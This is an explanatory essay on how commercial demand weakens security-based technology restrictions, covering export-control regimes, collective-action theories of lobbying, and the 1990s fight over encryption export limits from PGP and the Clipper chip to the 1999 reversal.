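# How Commercial Demand Weakens Restrictions on Technology

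## How governments restrict technology and what commercial demand does to the limits

Governments restrict some technologies because an adversary could put them to military use. Many of these technologies also have large civilian markets, and governments sometimes lift the restrictions. Until 2000, the United States deliberately degraded the GPS signal that civilians received. In May of that year, Clinton (2000) announced in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* that this would end at midnight, which made civilian positions up to ten times more accurate. By then GPS had more than 4 million users and an $8 billion market, according to a White House fact sheet, *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000).

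Other restrictions hold. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest circuits on computer chips, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them. China is a big customer for ASML's other machines. Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026) reports that the company expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. Yet IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked the first EUV sale to China in 2019. ASML has still never shipped an EUV machine there.

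One of the two cases supports the familiar claim that a large civilian market tends to weaken security restrictions on a technology, and the other contradicts it. Testing the claim requires defining some terms first, because governments restrict technology in several ways and a restriction can weaken without being repealed.

### Lists, licences and thresholds

Most security restrictions on commercial technology are export controls, which require a government licence to supply a product, software or know-how to certain foreign countries or persons. Officials grant licences case by case or for a whole class of sales. The controls relevant here apply mainly to dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The GPS restriction was different because it lowered the quality of a service for every civilian, at home and abroad.

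The modern American system began in 1940, when Congress let the president control exports of military equipment. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021), a Congressional Research Service study, traces how the system became permanent in practice during the Cold War. Today the Commerce Department regulates dual-use exports under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled items, and whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, destination, buyer and intended use. The rules also cover know-how, so an engineer who explains a controlled process to a foreign colleague in California may need a licence, just as if the explanation had been sent abroad.

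For many products, the list sets a performance level, called the control threshold, above which a sale needs a licence. Engineers keep improving the products, so a threshold that once covered only specialised equipment can eventually cover ordinary goods unless officials revise it. Decontrol means taking a product off the list or raising the threshold above the product's performance.

American export controls require licences for only a small share of sales. Fergusson and colleagues put listed goods at 13.7% of American exports by value in 2019, but most of those could be shipped without a licence. Only 0.4% of exports, worth $6.3 billion, needed one. Commerce approved about 85% of applications for physical goods, refused about 1% and returned the rest. The refusal rate is probably low partly because firms didn't pursue sales they expected Commerce to refuse, so refusals are a poor measure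 of what the controls cost.

Arms fall under a stricter regime, the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Exporting nearly anything on the department's munitions list requires a licence, whatever the buyer intends to do with it, and a manufacturer of listed items must register and pay a yearly fee even if it never exports. Under the EAR, a foreign product generally needs American permission for re-export only if controlled American content exceeds 25% of its value, whereas under ITAR a single controlled component of any value triggers the requirement. A foreign satellite maker that fits one ITAR part therefore puts the whole satellite under American control, which gives it a reason to buy the part elsewhere. Removing American parts to escape American rules is called designing out.

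Moving a product from ITAR to the EAR therefore loosens the restrictions on it, even though it stays on a control list. The Obama administration moved many parts and components from ITAR to the EAR. Between 2010 and 2018, the State Department's yearly caseload fell by 56% and Commerce's rose by 55%, while their combined caseload fell from 104,133 to 71,294.

Licensing also depends on which department makes the final decision. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may all review a dual-use licence application, and a dispute can go as high as the president. Until 2018, the Commerce Department could still cast the deciding vote to approve a licence over the other departments' objections, and some observers complained that the Defense Department's objections were given too little weight. That year, Congress began requiring a majority of the agencies to approve licences for commercial satellites,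 emerging technologies and the know-how behind the hottest parts of jet engines.

### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

An American refusal achieves little if a French or Japanese firm will sell the same thing. In 1949 the United States and its main European allies therefore set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep strategic goods from the Communist countries. Its members, who eventually numbered 17, met in Paris and agreed on three lists, covering industrial, atomic and military items. CoCom had no treaty, but it worked by consensus, so any member could veto another's sale. The United States was the most likely to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006).

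Enforcement was looser than the veto suggests. Each government applied the lists through its own laws, and France, Britain and West Germany often seemed keener on exports than on limits. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, add that only the United States controlled re-exports, and that governments overlooked most evasions. One exception involved Toshiba Machine of Japan and the Norwegian state firm Kongsberg, which in the early 1980s sold computer-controlled machining equipment that helped the Soviet Union build quieter submarines. The United States sanctioned the Norwegian supplier and banned Toshiba imports in response. Galeev and Sastry still judge that CoCom broadly worked, because it kept the leading industrial powers roughly aligned for 45 years.

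CoCom ended on 31 March 1994 because its members no longer thought an East–West embargo was the right basis for export controls. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, received final agreement from 33 founding states in July 1996, according to its official history. Members share control lists and exchange information, but each makes its own licensing decisions, a principle diplomats call national discretion, and none can veto another's sale. A member may sell what another has just refused to sell ("undercutting"), provided it notifies the others within 60 days. The United States proposed a ban on undercutting in 1999, but Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked it.

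The loss of the veto made it easier for commercial demand to weaken restrictions. Under CoCom, Washington could stop an allied firm from filling an order that an American firm had to turn down. Since then, it has had to persuade or threaten its allies. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in late 2026, is a threat. It would give allies 150 days to match American limits on chipmaking tools for China, after which the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls directly to the allies' equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

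CoCom existed to prevent what American law calls foreign availability, which means that buyers can get a comparable product from suppliers outside the restricting country. Congress has told the government to take it into account since 1969. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets four tests. The item must actually be available to the restricted country, come from a source outside the United States, be of comparable quality, and be available in quantities large enough to make the American control ineffective. Any company can submit evidence, including rivals' catalogues and photographs, and the secretary of commerce then has four months to decide. If the finding favours the company, the government drops the licence requirement or grants the disputed licence, unless it has a foreign-policy reason to refuse or the president overrides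 the finding on security grounds. A president who overrides a finding must negotiate with the supplying governments to shut off the foreign source.

Exporters and officials have long disagreed about how a product's quality should affect the decision to allow its sale. Fergusson and colleagues reproduce a passage from a 1969 House hearing describing exporters' complaint that officials treated an American product's superiority as a reason to refuse the sale, even though that superiority was what had attracted the customer. The exporters argued that if American firms waited until foreign rivals caught up, they would be permanently shut out of the market. An official could accept this argument and still refuse the sale, because the control keeps the technology from the buyer until rivals catch up.

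### Five routes from demand to a weaker limit

Lobbying is the most visible way commercial demand weakens restrictions. Firms that stand to lose sales press legislators and officials to loosen a rule or to write it narrowly in the first place. After Congress told the Commerce Department in 2018 to control "emerging technologies", industry groups asked for narrow definitions. The department then controlled individual items, such as certain software for analysing satellite and aerial imagery, rather than artificial intelligence as a field.

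Sellers and buyers can also work around a limit without changing it. A seller may release a compliance product, redesigned to fall just under the threshold. A buyer may settle for something the rule does not cover. For example, IO+ reports that Chinese chipmakers who could not get EUV machines bought more than $13 billion worth of older deep-ultraviolet machines between 2024 and early 2026. They used these to make advanced chips by exposing each wafer several times, which cost more and produced more waste.

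Foreign substitutes also weaken restrictions. In an essay for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, James Lewis writes that foreign makers of satellites and encryption software advertised their products as "ITAR-free", and that Turkey built its own drone industry after the United States refused to sell it drones. Once such suppliers exist, the restricting country loses sales and gains little security.

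The state may depend on the firms it restricts. Armed forces buy from companies that also need civilian and foreign customers, so the government can lose a supplier if its controls cut those companies' income. Lewis blames tighter controls in the 1980s for driving American machine-tool makers out of business and leaving the country reliant on foreign ones, but he gives no figures that separate the effect of the controls from that of ordinary foreign competition.

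Restrictions can be impractical to enforce when there are too many units of a product to track. Galeev and Sastry describe this as a frequent failure of CoCom. Governments could not follow controlled products after they left the factory, and smugglers took advantage by shipping them through third countries and falsely declaring the end user. EUV machines are far easier to track because each weighs about 180 tonnes (DutchNews, 2026) and ASML builds them in small numbers.

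### What counts as dissolving, and what else can cause it

A restriction counts as dissolved if the government does any of four things. It may repeal the restriction, as it did with the degraded GPS signal. It may keep the rule but raise its threshold until everything most customers want falls below it. It may stop enforcing the rule, which is roughly how Galeev and Sastry describe the treatment of most CoCom violations. Or it may replace a broad rule with a narrower one. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* analyses one such case, in which the second Trump administration allowed sales of certain advanced chips to China, subject to a security review in the United States and a 25% tariff.

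Narrower rules are the hardest to score because officials may have kept the part of the restriction that protected something, or only a formality. Telling which requires comparing what the buyer could get before and after the change.

A control has not dissolved if it still makes an opponent's programmes more expensive and its products less capable, even if many smugglers get past it. Lewis grants that controls can do this, though he thinks most of them backfire. Workarounds do not prove that a control has dissolved either, because a government can respond by tightening it. The Netherlands blocked EUV sales in 2019, then limited exports of some of the older deep-ultraviolet machines in 2023.

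Even when a restriction was clearly lifted, commercial demand may not have been the cause. Clinton's GPS statement gave commercial reasons, but it also cited threat assessments that found little risk in the change and a newly demonstrated ability to deny the signal region by region. The secretary of defense had recommended the change. A president announcing such a decision has good reason to play down the security risk, so the statement alone cannot show which consideration mattered most. The American liberalisation of 1969 is similarly ambiguous, because companies were complaining about European and Japanese competitors at the same time as relations with the Soviet Union were starting to thaw. For CoCom, the changed threat looks like the stronger cause, since its members agreed to disband it only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

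Courts can also strike down a rule for reasons that have nothing to do with sales. Technical progress is harder to separate from demand, because civilian customers pay for much of it. Lewis recalls that steady improvements in chips weakened the computer controls of the 1990s, as did buyers' ability to combine several uncontrolled chips into one powerful machine. A growing market helped produce those better and cheaper chips, so demand helped make the controls obsolete even where no company asked for a change.

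To tell these causes apart, it helps to know whether the rule changed when the market grew, or when a court ruled or an enemy disappeared. It also helps to know which officials asked for the change, and whether a product in equally high demand stayed restricted. Lewis's list consists almost entirely of controls he considers failures, with the know-how for military jet-engine parts as a brief exception. The list can show that demand sometimes overcomes restrictions, but an estimate of how often must also include the restrictions that survived.

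## Why companies often out-lobby the defenders of a restriction

Political pressure can end a restriction even when it is worth more to a country than it costs the country's exporters. The standard explanation comes from the economist Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), who asked why some groups organise to press their interests while others, often much larger, do not.

### Olson's argument about group size

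Olson argued that self-interest usually keeps members of a large group from acting on a shared interest, contrary to what many social scientists of his day assumed. If a law would benefit a million people, each of them enjoys the benefit whether or not they helped to pass it, and no single contribution noticeably changes the outcome. A self-interested member therefore leaves the work to others, even when all million agree on the goal. Large groups organise only if somebody can compel members to contribute or can offer them something that outsiders don't get. American farmers, for example, joined their county Farm Bureaus partly because members got priority access to the government's agricultural adviser.

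In a small group, one member's share of the gain may exceed the whole cost of securing it, so that member comes out ahead even if it pays the full cost alone. The other members then benefit without paying, which Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small. Even small groups tend to do less than would be best for the group, because whoever pays considers only its own share of the gain.

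Many industries contain few enough firms to fit this description. Olson cites a count of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. A company that lobbies for something only it will use, such as a licence for its own product, has no free riders. Kim and Milner, who assembled data on lobbying by American public companies, argue that multinationals have particular reason to lobby individually, because their size makes political activity relatively cheap and their foreign operations raise the amount each can gain from it.

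Suppose, with invented numbers, that an export rule costs each of five firms $2 billion a year and gives each of 300 million people an expected security benefit worth $50 a year. The public gains $15 billion and the firms lose $10 billion, so repeal would leave the country $5 billion a year worse off.

Now suppose that a $20 million lobbying campaign raises the chance of repeal by two percentage points. For a firm that would gain $2 billion from repeal, the campaign is worth $40 million, so the firm can profitably pay for it even if the other four contribute nothing. An equally effective campaign to keep the rule would be worth $300 million to the public but only $1 to each person. It would cost about 7 cents a person, yet nobody has a self-interested reason to contribute, because one contribution changes nothing and learning about the rule takes more than a dollar's worth of time. In Olson's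 formula, F is one-fifth for a firm and one in 300 million for a citizen.

### Why legislators listen

Olson's argument explains who lobbies better than it explains why politicians respond. The economist George Stigler offered an explanation for their response in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Elections are infrequent and cover many issues, so voters have little reason to study a policy that costs each of them a few dollars. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries gives all ten a reason to back an opponent. The many people who would have paid a little for each favour are unlikely to notice the refusal, let alone vote because of it.

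Stigler went further in his best-known claim, that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. An essay in ProMarket on the article's fiftieth anniversary says that he "overclaims" here. Export controls are an obvious problem for the claim, since exporters rarely ask for limits on their own sales. Stigler acknowledged that some rules burden the industry they cover, but he thought such rules were exceptional.

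Stigler also showed how a security argument can serve an industry. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers $5 billion a year or more, and their defenders said the country needed a domestic supply in case of war. He pointed out that a tariff would have served that purpose more cheaply, because the Treasury would have kept the revenue. In his view, refiners preferred quotas to a cash subsidy because they would have had to share the subsidy with every new refiner.

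Stigler's statistical evidence was weak, as he admitted. He tested whether the larger and more urban of 11 occupations won state licensing earlier, and more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. One result is relevant to security restrictions. Veterinarians, whose customers are mainly livestock farmers, obtained licensing later in states with more livestock per rural resident. That fits his argument that an organised opponent can delay what an organised group wants.

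The political scientist James Q. Wilson took opponents into account. He sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated on a few organised parties or diffuse, meaning spread thinly over many people. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982) summarises the four kinds of politics that result. The examples below come from *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter by the Princeton political scientist Charles Cameron.

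| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | Interest-group politics: workplace safety rules, with unions against employers | Entrepreneurial politics: the closing of tax loopholes in 1986 |
| **Diffuse costs** | Client politics: price supports for sugar growers | Majoritarian politics: the Sherman Antitrust Act |

On the simplest reading, a new export control is an example of entrepreneurial politics. A few exporters bear the cost, everyone shares the benefit, and a determined official or legislator has to push the rule through. A proposal to lift the same control is client politics, because a few exporters gain while everyone else bears slightly more risk. The exporters are better organised in both contests, but removing a rule is still harder for them than blocking one because, as Cameron stresses, getting anything enacted in American politics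 is difficult.

### Lost sales are easier to count than prevented harm

The $50 benefit in the invented example is an average over possible futures. It might come from preventing a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $5,000 a person. If a government repealed the rule, there would still be about a 90% chance of no disaster in the next ten years, and repeal would look harmless all that time.

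The eventual victims can't lobby in advance because they don't know who they are. Cameron gives the example of future victims of gun violence. Officials may know of a threat only from intelligence that they can't publish, and years may pass before anyone learns that a buyer put a product to military use. DeLong reports a related objection to Wilson's table from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked what happens when, as is common, nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed.

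Companies count their sales every quarter. Export Compliance Daily's *More Companies Report Losing China Sales Due to Export Controls, Survey Shows* (2025) describes a survey in which nearly half of the firms said they had lost sales to foreign competitors because of American controls. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) cites official figures showing that the average licence application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. Both documents give legislators specific figures to quote. But firms that want looser controls have a reason to report large losses, and lost sales don't measure what the controls prevented.

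The broader claim that controls weaken the American chip industry has less support than these surveys might suggest. *Collateral Damage*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, could cite only one prominent study that had measured the effect on the industry. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* calls the debate over how much control is needed for security "largely anecdotal" and reports a study that found no effect on innovation.

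### Restrictions have organised defenders too

The worked example leaves out the people whose job is security. Defence departments, intelligence agencies and police forces have staff, budgets and direct access to political leaders. They don't face Olson's free-rider problem, because taxpayers already fund them to argue for the restriction. Legislators who built their reputations on opposing a foreign rival also have a personal stake in keeping it. When these defenders take part, the contest looks more like Wilson's interest-group politics, and the outcome depends partly on procedure, such as whether the Defense Department can block a licence or only object to it.

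Wilson also gave a reason to expect officials to be cautious. He thought regulatory agencies wanted to avoid catastrophe and scandal more than they wanted power. DeLong's example is the Food and Drug Administration, whose officials fear approving a harmful drug more than they fear the deaths of patients a delayed drug might have saved. An official who licenses exports has a similar incentive. If a licensed product turns up in an enemy's weapon, investigators will ask who approved it, but if the official refuses a harmless sale, few people outside the company will notice.

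The Commerce Department, which issues dual-use licences, may be a less reliable defender of a restriction than the armed forces. Export Compliance Daily's *Chips Act* reports that Nazak Nikakhtar, a former department official, said career staff there found it hard to shift from promoting exports to restricting them.

Some companies favour a restriction because it handicaps a competitor, so an industry does not always lobby as a bloc. Olson thought that a single industry often wins on narrow questions, such as a tariff or a tax loophole, because nobody else is organised. On questions that divide the whole nation, he thought, business faces other large organised groups and is no stronger than they are. An exporter should therefore do better while a control remains a technical matter for specialists than after it becomes a public argument about an enemy.

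A scandal can bring about that change quickly. Cameron describes how a disaster or a mass shooting makes the public care about a diffuse interest, and how opponents of new rules respond by calling for more study until attention fades. In 1999, after a scandal over American companies' help to Chinese rocket makers, Congress tightened the satellite export rules that the government had loosened three years earlier.

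Sociologists have also questioned whether large groups are as helpless as Olson thought. *Paradox of Group Size*, by Pamela Oliver and a co-author, argues that a larger population contains more money and more potential activists, so a campaign can start even if only a small proportion of people join. It notes that women and Black Americans have produced far larger movements than small constituencies have. The objection has some merit, but those movements drew on grievances that their members felt every day, and few people feel the absence of an export control in that way.

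### What studies of trade lobbying have found

The closest large-scale test of these ideas concerns tariffs. From 2018, the first Trump administration imposed tariffs on nearly all imports from China and let companies ask the US Trade Representative to exempt particular products. Applicants filed 52,746 requests by 2020, and officials granted 12.9% of them. *Trade lobbying works (for big firms)* (Eldes, Lee and Osgood, 2025) uses federal lobbying disclosures to identify which applicants had lobbied on these tariffs. It then compares their success with that of the other applicants, adjusting for the product, the industry, and the firm's size, campaign contributions and home-state politics.

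Lobbying was associated with a success rate 10 to 16 percentage points higher, about double the rate for applicants that didn't lobby. The advantage was much greater for larger firms. Among producers of goods, it was about 4 points for small firms, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but 40 points for large firms and 45 for very large ones. Lobbying made essentially no difference for firms that owned subsidiaries in China, although many were very large. Adding service companies to the sample narrowed the gaps, but the pattern remained.

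Companies with the strongest cases may also have been the most likely to lobby, and statistical adjustments cannot fully rule that out. Eldes and colleagues partly accept this, since they interpret lobbying as a costly signal by which firms showed officials how badly the tariffs would hurt them. They found no sign that donations to Republicans bought better treatment. In their account, officials wanted to reduce the damage to the American economy without appearing to abandon the tariffs, and so gave a limited number of exemptions to companies that employed many Americans.

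If they are right, Olson's theory explains only part of what happened. Small firms that paid for lobbying still gained little, so size seems to have influenced officials directly as well as giving firms a reason to organise. Officials refused 87% of requests for exceptions, and the tariffs themselves stayed in force. The results for firms with Chinese subsidiaries also suggest that officials may give less weight to requests from companies they associate with the rival country, which is a particular problem for exporters that want to sell there.

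Research on what legislators say about trade supports the same conclusion. Leung, a political scientist at the University of Washington, found that companies with complaints about discrimination or stolen intellectual property in China promoted anti-trade rhetoric among the legislators they lobbied. Companies that profited from trade with China were less effective at silencing critics of that trade, and they failed to get legislators to speak in favour of it. More broadly, Bauerle Danzman (2025) finds it puzzling that global companies have not lobbied effectively against the growing limits governments place on them, since earlier research had rated the largest and most international firms as the best placed to influence economic policy.

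### Predictions the cases can check

Olson's theory suggests that restrictions will weaken sooner when the losses fall on a few large companies than on many scattered users. GPS is a useful test because millions of people used the degraded signal, and each had little reason to lobby. If Olson was right, equipment makers or other organised users should have led the campaign to improve the signal.

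The form of a change offers another check, alongside its timing. Companies should win exceptions for their own products more often than outright repeal, because a company keeps the whole benefit of an exception but shares the benefit of repeal with its rivals. Nvidia's lobbying over AI chips for China can be used to test this, because so much of the business at stake belonged to one company.

Restrictions are likely to last longer where a security agency holds a veto or a company profits from them. Rules that a legislature tightened after a scandal are likely to loosen once the public loses interest, unless the scandal led to an agency or a statute that makes the tightening hard to undo.

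The theory can become impossible to refute, because when both sides have organised supporters, an observer can explain any result afterwards by saying the winner was better organised. A fair test has to establish who was organised, and how much each stood to gain or lose, without using the outcome as evidence. The strongest evidence against the theory would be a restriction that survived even though it cost a few large companies a great deal and had no agency or rival company behind it.

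## Encryption: from munition to mass-market product, 1991–2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, which a computer stores as a string of ones and zeros called bits. A 3-bit key has eight possible values and a 4-bit key has 16, because the extra bit can be either a zero or a one. An eavesdropper with no better method can try every key in turn (a brute-force search), so each added bit doubles the work.

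In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take the following times for the three key lengths that mattered most in the 1990s.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 9 days |
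| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

Lengthening a key from 40 to 56 bits multiplies the work of trying every possible key by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Going from 56 to 128 bits multiplies it by 2⁷², and a million such machines would still need about 120 trillion years. Yet a longer key costs a software company almost nothing. Key length was therefore an awkward threshold for controls, since a programmer could cross it with a small change to the code.

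### Why encryption counted as a weapon

After the Second World War, almost everyone who bought encryption equipment was a soldier, a spy or a diplomat. The State Department put all of it on the munitions list, as Diffie and Landau (2000) recount in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised the department on what to allow. The NSA had an interest in keeping good encryption from foreigners, because the more they used it, the less the agency could read.

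Civilian demand began in the 1970s. In 1977 the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a published 56-bit cipher, to protect its own unclassified data. Companies could use the cipher too. Meanwhile, academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first meeting to agree on a key. Online commerce later depended on it.

ITAR suited this market badly. An exporter had to name the final customer and wait weeks or months for approval, but software companies sold through resellers and often did not know who the final customer was. The arms-export law also applied regardless of whether a product was available abroad. In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading encryption company, on faster approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break such a key in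 about a month. Diffie and Landau point out that even this weak encryption would have hampered the NSA if enough people had used it, because interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select a message for recording.

The limit also affected Americans. The United States did not restrict domestic use of encryption, but most companies did not want to make two versions of a product, so the government used export controls to influence what they sold at home, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and many companies sold the weaker version everywhere.

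### PGP and the Clipper chip

In January 1991 Senator Joe Biden added language to an anti-terrorism bill that urged communications companies to ensure the government could obtain readable copies of messages when the law allowed. The proposal failed, but it prompted Phil Zimmermann, a programmer, to quickly release Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. PGP used keys far longer than the export rules permitted, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. US Customs began investigating its export in 1993. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason.

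By then MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that was easy to scan. The government did not object. It had reason to be careful, because the Justice Department had concluded by 1980 that applying ITAR to publications was unconstitutional, as Foley (2019) notes in *Regulating Contested Reality*. In 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department about a cryptography textbook and learned that anyone could export the book, but that a floppy disk holding the same code needed a licence. In 1997 volunteers in Europe rebuilt a later version of PGP by scanning thousands of printed pages that had left the United States legally.

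The NSA seems to have worried less about PGP than about encryption built into popular products. Stewart Baker, then the agency's top lawyer, said in an interview for *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that the NSA would gladly have let hobbyists write what they liked if no company earning over $10 million a year ever wrote an encryption program. Small developers made mistakes that the agency could exploit, and most people found PGP too hard to use.

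The Clinton administration responded in April 1993 by announcing the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit cipher designed by the NSA. Under an arrangement called key escrow, two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in. Companies could choose whether to use the chip, but the government planned to buy so many Clipper devices that the rest of the market would adopt them too.

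The market did not accept the Clipper chip. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that only two of 320 public comments on the plan were favourable, and that 80% of Americans opposed it in a March 1994 poll. In mid-1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the system. Each Clipper device sent a block of data that police needed to identify the key, and the receiving device verified the block with a checksum of only 16 bits. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average, and then hold an encrypted conversation that the government could not unlock.

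Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's finding the death blow. Jarvis and Martin disagree, since none of the people they interviewed considered it decisive and the administration pursued key escrow until 1997. They differ partly over whether the question is about the Clipper chip or key escrow in general. The finding helped end the chip, but officials kept key escrow and renamed it key recovery, with approved private companies holding the spare keys.

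No redesign could make key recovery easy to sell abroad, because foreign banks had little reason to buy a product that the US government could unlock when they could buy an alternative that it couldn't. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, conceded in an internal memo that recoverable products cost more and worked less well. *U.S. Official Cites Key Escrow Flaws* (1998) quotes his admission that "our own police do not use recoverable encryption products". The United States also needed other countries to adopt the system, but in 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse it and the European Commission rejected it outright.

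### Netscape and the 56-bit offer

The web turned encryption into something ordinary shoppers needed. Netscape offered Americans a version of its leading browser with 128-bit keys and sold foreigners one that kept only 40 bits of the key secret. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message protected by the export version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and two supercomputers that were otherwise idle.

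Brokat, a German firm, sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European internet-banking market, according to a government advisory committee quoted in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999). Encryption brought in at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue, but the committee worried that American companies would lose the larger sale because their products lacked strong encryption.

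In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to building key recovery into later ones. Permission would last six months at a time, and companies could lose it if they made too little progress. More than fifty companies eventually joined an alliance to develop key recovery, though some kept lobbying against it.

The administration also moved commercial encryption from ITAR to the EAR through *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control* (1996), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security). This loosened restrictions less than such a move normally does. The staff who handled encryption also moved from State to Commerce, and the EAR's usual exceptions for published software and for software already available abroad did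 not apply to encryption. Posting an encryption program on an open website could still count as exporting it.

The 56-bit offer ended before its two years were up. In July 1998 a machine built by the Electronic Frontier Foundation found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours. That September the administration lifted its restrictions on 56-bit exports and stopped requiring key-recovery plans. By then customers wanted 128-bit encryption, so the 56-bit limit no longer mattered much to the government or the industry.

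### The coalition and its numbers

Opposition to Clipper united groups that seldom worked together. Within weeks of the announcement, Apple, AT&T, IBM, Microsoft and others joined privacy groups in a letter to Clinton. Civil-liberties organisations gathered more than 50,000 signatures on an electronic petition, a large number for 1994. The Cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers who saw encryption as a defence against the state, organised a boycott of AT&T because it had agreed to put Clipper in a telephone.

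Microsoft supplied much of the money and direction for the campaign against the controls. Bill Gates and Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA Data Security, spent a day planning how to end them, and Gates referred Bidzos to lobbyists with access to Clinton's circle. Baker recalls that Microsoft did most of its lobbying through trade associations it dominated and also supported the privacy groups. This is close to what Olson predicted, because one company stood to gain so much that it could carry a large share of a campaign that benefited everyone. The privacy groups gave the campaign a public cause, and Baker says that Silicon Valley and the privacy community usually win when they work together.

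The coalition also produced figures on the number of foreign encryption products. In 1993 the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, counted 143 foreign products and 133 American ones. By December 1997 a continuing survey by Trusted Information Systems, a security company, had found 656 foreign products in 29 countries. Hoffman and colleagues updated the survey in 1999 and found 805 in 35 countries, at least 167 of which used ciphers stronger than DES. Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobbying coalition of companies and other opponents of the controls, paid for part of the 1999 update. Two of the update's five authors worked for Network Associates, which by then owned PGP.

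The funding doesn't make the counts wrong, and the study lists the products and their makers by name. But the counts don't measure sales. The 1997 survey also listed 963 American products, more than those of all other countries combined. In 1996 a joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that American software still dominated world markets. It also found that customers could not judge a product's strength and sometimes picked a foreign one because of the claims on its label, so a weak foreign program marked "DES" could take a sale from a better American one.

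Estimates of lost sales were less reliable. *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (DRG, 1996) repeated a newspaper report of a study that forecast losses of up to 30% of $200 billion in computer sales. Thirteen large technology companies, including IBM and AT&T, had sponsored the study. Even opponents of the controls found the forecast hard to believe. In the mailing-list thread *A little skepticism over $60 billion* (1996), one of them asked whether purchasing agents would really give up IBM mainframes and Windows over the lack of an encryption program.

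In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, put the losses over five years at between $35 billion and $96 billion. According to Gillogly (1998), in *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*, the study's main author called it the first systematic calculation from outside the high-tech industry. Mandatory key escrow would raise the top figure to $140 billion, which implies about $9 billion a year for escrow alone. McCullagh (1998), in *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*, compared this with the Congressional Budget Office's estimate that escrow would cost consumers between $200 million and $2 billion a year.

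Lost sales also overstate the harm to a country, because the workers and money that would have gone into them can usually produce something else. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* gives estimates of $500 million to $14 billion for the net loss from the entire American export control system. The industry's figures were still useful in Congress, where supporters of the controls had no comparable number for the value of intercepted messages.

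### The courts, the SAFE Act and the reversal of 1999

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued with EFF's backing. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel upheld her decision by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority reasoned that programmers write source code for other people to read, so a licence requirement restricted expression before publication. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and no court could review the refusal. The majority held that the First Amendment did not allow officials that much discretion.

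Representative Bob Goodlatte first introduced the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act in 1996. It would have prohibited mandatory key escrow and removed most export limits. By 1999 it had 258 sponsors in the House, well over a majority but fewer than the 290 votes needed to override a veto if every member voted. All five committees with jurisdiction, including those for the armed services and intelligence, had sent it forward. A milder bill, discussed at a Senate hearing that year, would have allowed the export of strong encryption wherever foreign products of equal strength were generally available.

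The House never voted on SAFE. On 16 September 1999 the White House announced that it would lift nearly all limits on retail encryption, whatever the key length. The rule followed on 14 January 2000. Diffie and Landau argue that the administration loosened the limits by regulation to keep Congress from doing so by statute, since a regulation let officials set the conditions and change them later.

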